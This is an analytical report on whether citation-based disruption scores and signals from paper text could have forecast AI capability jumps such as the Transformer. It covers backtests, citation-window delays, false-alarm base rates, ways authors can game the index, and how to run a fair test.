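| | Transformers replace recurrent networks | Deep networks replace hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|
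| Landmark paper | Second quarter of 2017 | Fourth quarter of 2012 (AlexNet) |
| Adoption of the old method | Alarm in first quarter of 2016 | Fell, no alarm |
| Contestation | No alarm | Alarm in first quarter of 2013 |
| Surprise | No usable signal | Alarm in first quarter of 2014 |
| Stress | No alarm | Alarm in second quarter of 2014 |
| Earliest possible CD5 | Second quarter of 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2017 |

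The main result is that the text signal led CD5 by 25 quarters in language research. Twenty of those quarters come from CD5's five-year delay, so any measure available on the day the Transformer paper appeared would have had the same 20-quarter lead. The text signal preceded the paper itself by only five quarters.

In computer vision, the earliest alarm came one quarter after AlexNet, so it gave no advance warning. It came 19 quarters before CD5's only because CD5 was late. A forecaster who followed the ImageNet competition would have seen the jump in capability before the text signal moved.

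### Did the signal anticipate the Transformer?

The five-quarter early warning is doubtful because the alarm went off when recurrent networks were becoming more popular. Adoption, the share of papers that rely on recurrence, rose from a baseline average of about 0.20 to 0.61 in early 2016, and this rise set off the alarm. A forecaster who saw it at the time would have had good reason to bet on recurrent networks rather than against them.

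Many of the earlier papers used statistical methods or word vectors instead of recurrent networks, so the signal may only have detected the arrival of recurrent networks, which the Transformer happened to replace soon afterwards. Contestation and stress, which should rise as researchers lose confidence in a method, never crossed their thresholds. The same rule would presumably have raised an alarm about Transformers as they took over, yet today's large language models still use them.

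The date of the alarm also depends on where the baseline ends. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings as a check, and adoption crossed its threshold in 74% of them, always between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. The three baseline periods they tried ended in late 2014, mid-2015 and late 2015, so the earliest possible alarms were in the first quarter of 2015, the third quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. These dates span exactly the same range as the actual alarms. Adoption may already have been high when the baseline ended, in which case the alarm date is little evidence of when it rose.

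Choosing which belief to track is another problem. Nobody in 2013 had a special reason to monitor whether papers relied on recurrence. The researchers therefore had a model list the assumptions in each abstract without telling it which one mattered, and then grouped the answers. Recurrence emerged as one of 16 groups, but it ranked only 11th in size. An analyst without hindsight would have had to track all 16, with separate adoption, contestation and stress signals for each, or 48 series in total. If each series had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the decade, the analyst should expect two or three false alarms.

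The experiment can't provide a real false-alarm rate because it has only one comparison topic in each field. In the language comparison topic, no signal crossed its threshold. In the vision comparison topic, stress crossed its threshold in 2015 and contestation crossed its own in late 2017, as deep learning spread to that topic too.

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also compared adoption with other measures that they describe as equally fast. Adoption separated sequence-modelling papers from a control group with an AUC of 0.99, while none of the other measures exceeded 0.38. However, the control papers mention attention or Transformers without being about sequence modelling, so there is little reason to expect them to rely on recurrence. The high AUC is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence that adoption is useful for forecasting.

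One of the rivals was a stand-in for EDM, and it differs a lot from the original. It uses vectors calculated from text instead of from walks through the citation network:

average over citing papers of [cos(citing paper, focal paper) − cos(citing paper, average reference)]

This variant of the embedding disruptiveness measure (EDM) is high when later papers resemble the focal paper more than they resemble its sources. It never produced a warning, but that isn't evidence against the original EDM. It also requires citing papers, so it generally isn't available on the day of publication.

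Hindsight could have affected the labels as well. OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini long after Transformers had become dominant, and this may have influenced how the model labelled old abstracts. The researchers instructed it to use no outside knowledge and to quote the words behind each judgement, and a check of 38 positive labels found that all were supported. Two people then labelled about 100 abstracts and agreed closely on which methods relied on recurrence. This is good evidence that the label is meaningful, but the two people also knew that Transformers had become dominant.

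The researchers acknowledge that they picked both cases because the shifts were already well documented. Their method is still promising as a cheap way to follow changes as they happen, since the whole experiment cost less than $11 in model fees. The results are much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the Transformer.

### Shorter citation windows

Shortening the window from five years to three would have made D available for the Transformer paper in mid-2020, the year of GPT-3. That is still late for a warning, and the score would be less reliable.

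*Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (Chen, Bornmann and Bu, 2025) compared papers' early disruption scores with their final ones in economics, physics, immunology and nursing. With a three-year window, every correlation was below 0.8. In economics, the early score had the same sign as the final score for half of the papers after three years, 70% after five, and more than 80% after ten.

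Most of the shortfall comes from papers that have no score yet. The analysis required at least five citations, and only 60% of the economics papers had reached that number within three years. Among papers with a score, more than 80% already had their final sign.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers have negative scores. In *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025), only 16% of 52,766 papers had a D above zero. An analyst who called every paper consolidating, without checking any citations, would have been right 84% of the time.

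Identifying the most disruptive papers is a harder test, and closer to what a forecaster needs. From scores five years after publication, Chen and colleagues could identify just over 60% of the economics papers that ended up in the top tenth for disruption, and about half in the other fields. About a quarter of the economics papers that were in the top tenth at five years later dropped out.

Early scores also tend to understate disruption. In economics, 7.8% of papers switched once from consolidating to disruptive, while 3.7% switched once in the other direction. Lin and colleagues advise against five-year windows because D can take ten years or more to settle, especially for disruptive papers.

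*Same data may bring conflict results* (Liang, Jiang and Hou, 2020) compared 646 Nobel Prize-winning papers with others from the same journal issues. The prizewinners had a lower median D than the other papers for at least the first four years in physics, six in chemistry and ten in medicine. Using D as an early warning would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

None of this research covers computer science, where citations arrive faster, so a three-year window would probably leave fewer machine learning papers without a score. But the first users of a new method would still cite the old one for comparison, which makes the paper that introduced the new method look consolidating when a forecaster most needs to notice it.

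### Predicting disruption from text

Analysts could avoid the wait altogether by predicting a paper's eventual D from its text. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* describes the most informative test. A language model summarised each paper. The researchers then measured how much its summary differed from those of earlier papers and whether similar papers had recently become more common. They then trained a program to predict which papers would have a D above zero.

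| Information used | Share of flagged papers that were disruptive |
|---|---|
| None (flagging at random) | 16% |
| Basic facts such as year and number of references, plus subfield | 31% |
| Basic facts plus distance from earlier papers | 41% |
| Everything | 45% |

The text clearly helps, but more than half of the flags are wrong even when the program uses every type of information. Judging from the reported figures, the program found only a little over half of the disruptive papers. The last row has an unfair advantage because some of its topic measures used the whole collection, including papers published later.

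Basic facts and subfield alone nearly double the success rate. The basic facts include the number of references, which directly affects D, so the program may partly be predicting the length of the reference list. A score just above zero is also a very low threshold for disruption. Papers with high scores are much rarer, which makes them harder to learn from. *Structuring Scientific Innovation* (2025) describes a language model that predicts D for a combination of a problem and a method, and its training procedure has to give extra weight to rare cases.

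In machine learning, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues trained a simple program to predict CD5 from abstracts, using 442 papers from before 2016. Its predictions never triggered an alarm, even though its training data included information that no forecaster could have had in early 2016. The five-year citation window for a 2013 paper, for example, didn't close until 2018. CD5 itself stayed near zero throughout the switch to Transformers, so even a perfect prediction of it would have given no warning.

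Asking a language model to judge disruption directly has not worked better. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were worse than chance at identifying the most cited ICLR submissions, even though the model had probably read about some of them in training. Huang also had five models rate the same 2,000 papers. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.60, but agreement on the actual scores was much lower, at 0.28, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A warning threshold of 8 out of 10 would therefore flag different papers depending on the model.

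A paper's novelty is a poor early estimate of its D score. Across 41 million papers, Li and colleagues found that those with more unusual combinations of sources tended to have lower D scores, even among papers with similar numbers of citations. They found the same pattern when they compared different versions of the same work.

Patent text can be used to forecast which technologies will be combined. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a model trained on patents to learn how inventors write about each category of technology. Categories that appear in similar contexts are more likely to appear together in a future patent, and the model predicted these new combinations better than much larger language models did. The forecasts can be checked against later patents, but a new combination may bring no jump in what the technology can do.

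### Flagging fast-growing topics

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tried to forecast which AI topics would take off. They extracted topics from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Their early-warning signature flags a topic that meets four criteria:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
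- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They applied these criteria to 223 topics as of 2022. A topic counted as having "exploded" if its annual paper count reached at least three times the 2022 level between 2023 and 2025.

| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
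| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The signature flagged 19 of the 30 topics that exploded, or 63%. Of all the topics it flagged, 27% exploded, twice the overall rate of 13.5%, compared with only 7% of those it didn't flag. The false alarms included federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays on many separate devices. The signature missed interpretability research, which grew 4.4-fold, because the topic was too old to meet the first criterion.

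The signature carries some information, but the test is easier to pass than it looks, because total papers at the five conferences grew by a factor of 2.3, from 8,733 in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025. A topic's paper count could therefore triple while its share of all papers rose by only a third.

The test is also not independent enough of the outcome, because Khanbayov and Kurban chose the criteria after studying five successful topics, even though they set the thresholds using data up to 2021. The five topics include large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting (a technique for representing scenes), which both grew rapidly during the test period.

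The only baseline for the signature was the overall rate of explosions. A harder test would compare it with a list of the 71 topics that grew fastest in 2022. One of the four criteria is already a growth rate, so the signature might be mostly a trend forecast with extra conditions.

Researchers often move into an area because somebody has just shown that it works, so even a perfect forecast of topics wouldn't forecast capability. The signature appears for reasoning in the 2025 data, when the number of papers rose from 47 to 216, but OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in 2024. Papers on language models stayed below 340 a year until 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025, well after GPT-3.

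### False alarms when jumps are rare

More than one in eight topics exploded, so it was fairly easy for a reasonable share of the flags to be correct, but papers that lead to capability jumps are far rarer.

Suppose a field publishes 40,000 papers, slightly more than ICLR received between 2017 and 2025, and ten of them lead to capability jumps. An analyst uses an excellent index, available on the day of publication, to flag the top 1% of papers, and catches eight of the ten.

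| | Leads to a jump | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 39,598 | 39,600 |
| Total | 10 | 39,990 | 40,000 |

Only 8 of the 400 flags, or 2%, are correct. If the two missed papers rank near the middle, the index has an AUC of about 0.9, higher than D's in any of the tests on prizewinners. For half of the flags to be correct while still catching eight papers, the index could raise only eight false alarms among 39,990 papers.

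A 2% success rate is still 80 times better than picking papers at random. Whether that is useful depends on what people do with the flagged papers. A team of specialists could read 400 of them, but a government could hardly prepare for 400 separate capability jumps.

A second test could narrow the list. For example, specialists might try each flagged method at several compute budgets and keep those whose advantage grows with scale. If seven of the eight important methods and 5% of the others passed, 27 papers would remain, and about a quarter of them would lead to jumps. Most of the useful information would then come from the experiments, and specialists would use the index to choose which methods to test.

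### Manipulating the index

If funders or forecasters started acting on disruption scores, authors would have a reason to raise them. In *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?*, Yang (2026) analyses three ways of doing this: merging records, adding papers and deleting papers. Platforms such as Google Scholar let authors do all three with their own papers.

Yang proves that finding a successful manipulation is generally NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the citation network grows. For merging, this holds even if an author wants to raise the score of only one paper and may merge only one group of records. Yang concludes that, in theory, the index resists manipulation well.

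This is less reassuring in practice, because a proof of this kind concerns the hardest possible networks, while a real author may have only a few papers and can try every option. Some of the cases Yang studies also have efficient solutions, such as choosing which papers to add when the author cares about only one score. The invented sequence model has a D of (60 − 40) / 400, or 0.05. If its authors wrote 20 short follow-up papers that cited the new model and not the older one, D would rise to (80 − 40) / 420, or 0.095. Excluding self-citations would prevent this, unless friends wrote the papers.

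Deleting papers is also easy if the author has one target paper and no limit on deletions. Removing every paper it cites leaves it with no recorded references, and Petersen and colleagues point out that such papers have the maximum score of 1.

Authors can raise D more simply, without any changes to the database, by citing fewer popular sources. When the invented paper cited a widely used optimiser, its D fell from 0.05 to −0.007. Leaving out that reference would restore the higher score, and few reviewers would object. They would be more likely to notice a missing citation to the older model.

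Authors could also game an index based on text instead of citations. They could get a high contestation score just by attacking the established method in the abstract, which takes even less effort than changing a reference list. Many authors already have reasons to exaggerate how much they depart from earlier work.

### How to run a fair backtest

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past dates, using only the information available at the time. For disruption indices, the analyst would pick a series of dates, such as the start of every quarter for ten years, and make a forecast at each one.

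Testing fairly whether an index could have warned of a past jump requires a copy of the citation database as it stood on each forecast date. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used a copy of OpenAlex from 27 February 2024. Where no old copy exists, an analyst can approximate one by removing every paper published after the forecast date. The approximation will be slightly better than the data available at the time, because database staff may since have added missing references or merged duplicate records. A language model used to read abstracts should also have no training data from after the forecast date. Few capable models meet this condition for the years before the Transformer, so text signals are easier to test fairly on recent jumps.

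The analyst should also choose the list of events before calculating any scores, for example every model more than six months ahead of the earlier trend. The test has to include quiet periods and methods that attracted a lot of attention but came to nothing, because otherwise the analyst cannot count false alarms.

The forecasts should be probabilities, so that the analyst can compare them with a trend forecast. A standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if a jump happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Zhou and colleagues also compare against a baseline when they require an index to add something beyond a plain citation count.

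Suppose two forecasters estimate, once a quarter for ten years, the probability that a jump will occur in the same quarter of the following year. Jumps occur in four of the 40 quarters. One, a trend forecaster, says 10% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.090. The other uses an indicator that raises eight alarms, and says 35% after an alarm and 5% otherwise.

| Jumps that followed an alarm | Brier score with the indicator | Brier score of the trend forecast |
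|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.072 | 0.090 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.087 | 0.090 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.102 | 0.090 |

The indicator looks useful if three jumps follow an alarm and harmful if only one does, but with so few events, the difference could easily be due to chance. Testing several areas of AI, such as vision, language and robotics, would provide more events, although a single new method can cause jumps in all of them at once.

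Forecasts about the future avoid the problem of hindsight. Khanbayov and Kurban have named topics to watch between 2026 and 2028, so anyone can compare their list with later conference programmes. Researchers using a disruption index could do the same for capability jumps by publishing a dated list of flagged papers, the probability of a jump in each area, and the trend forecast that the index has to beat.
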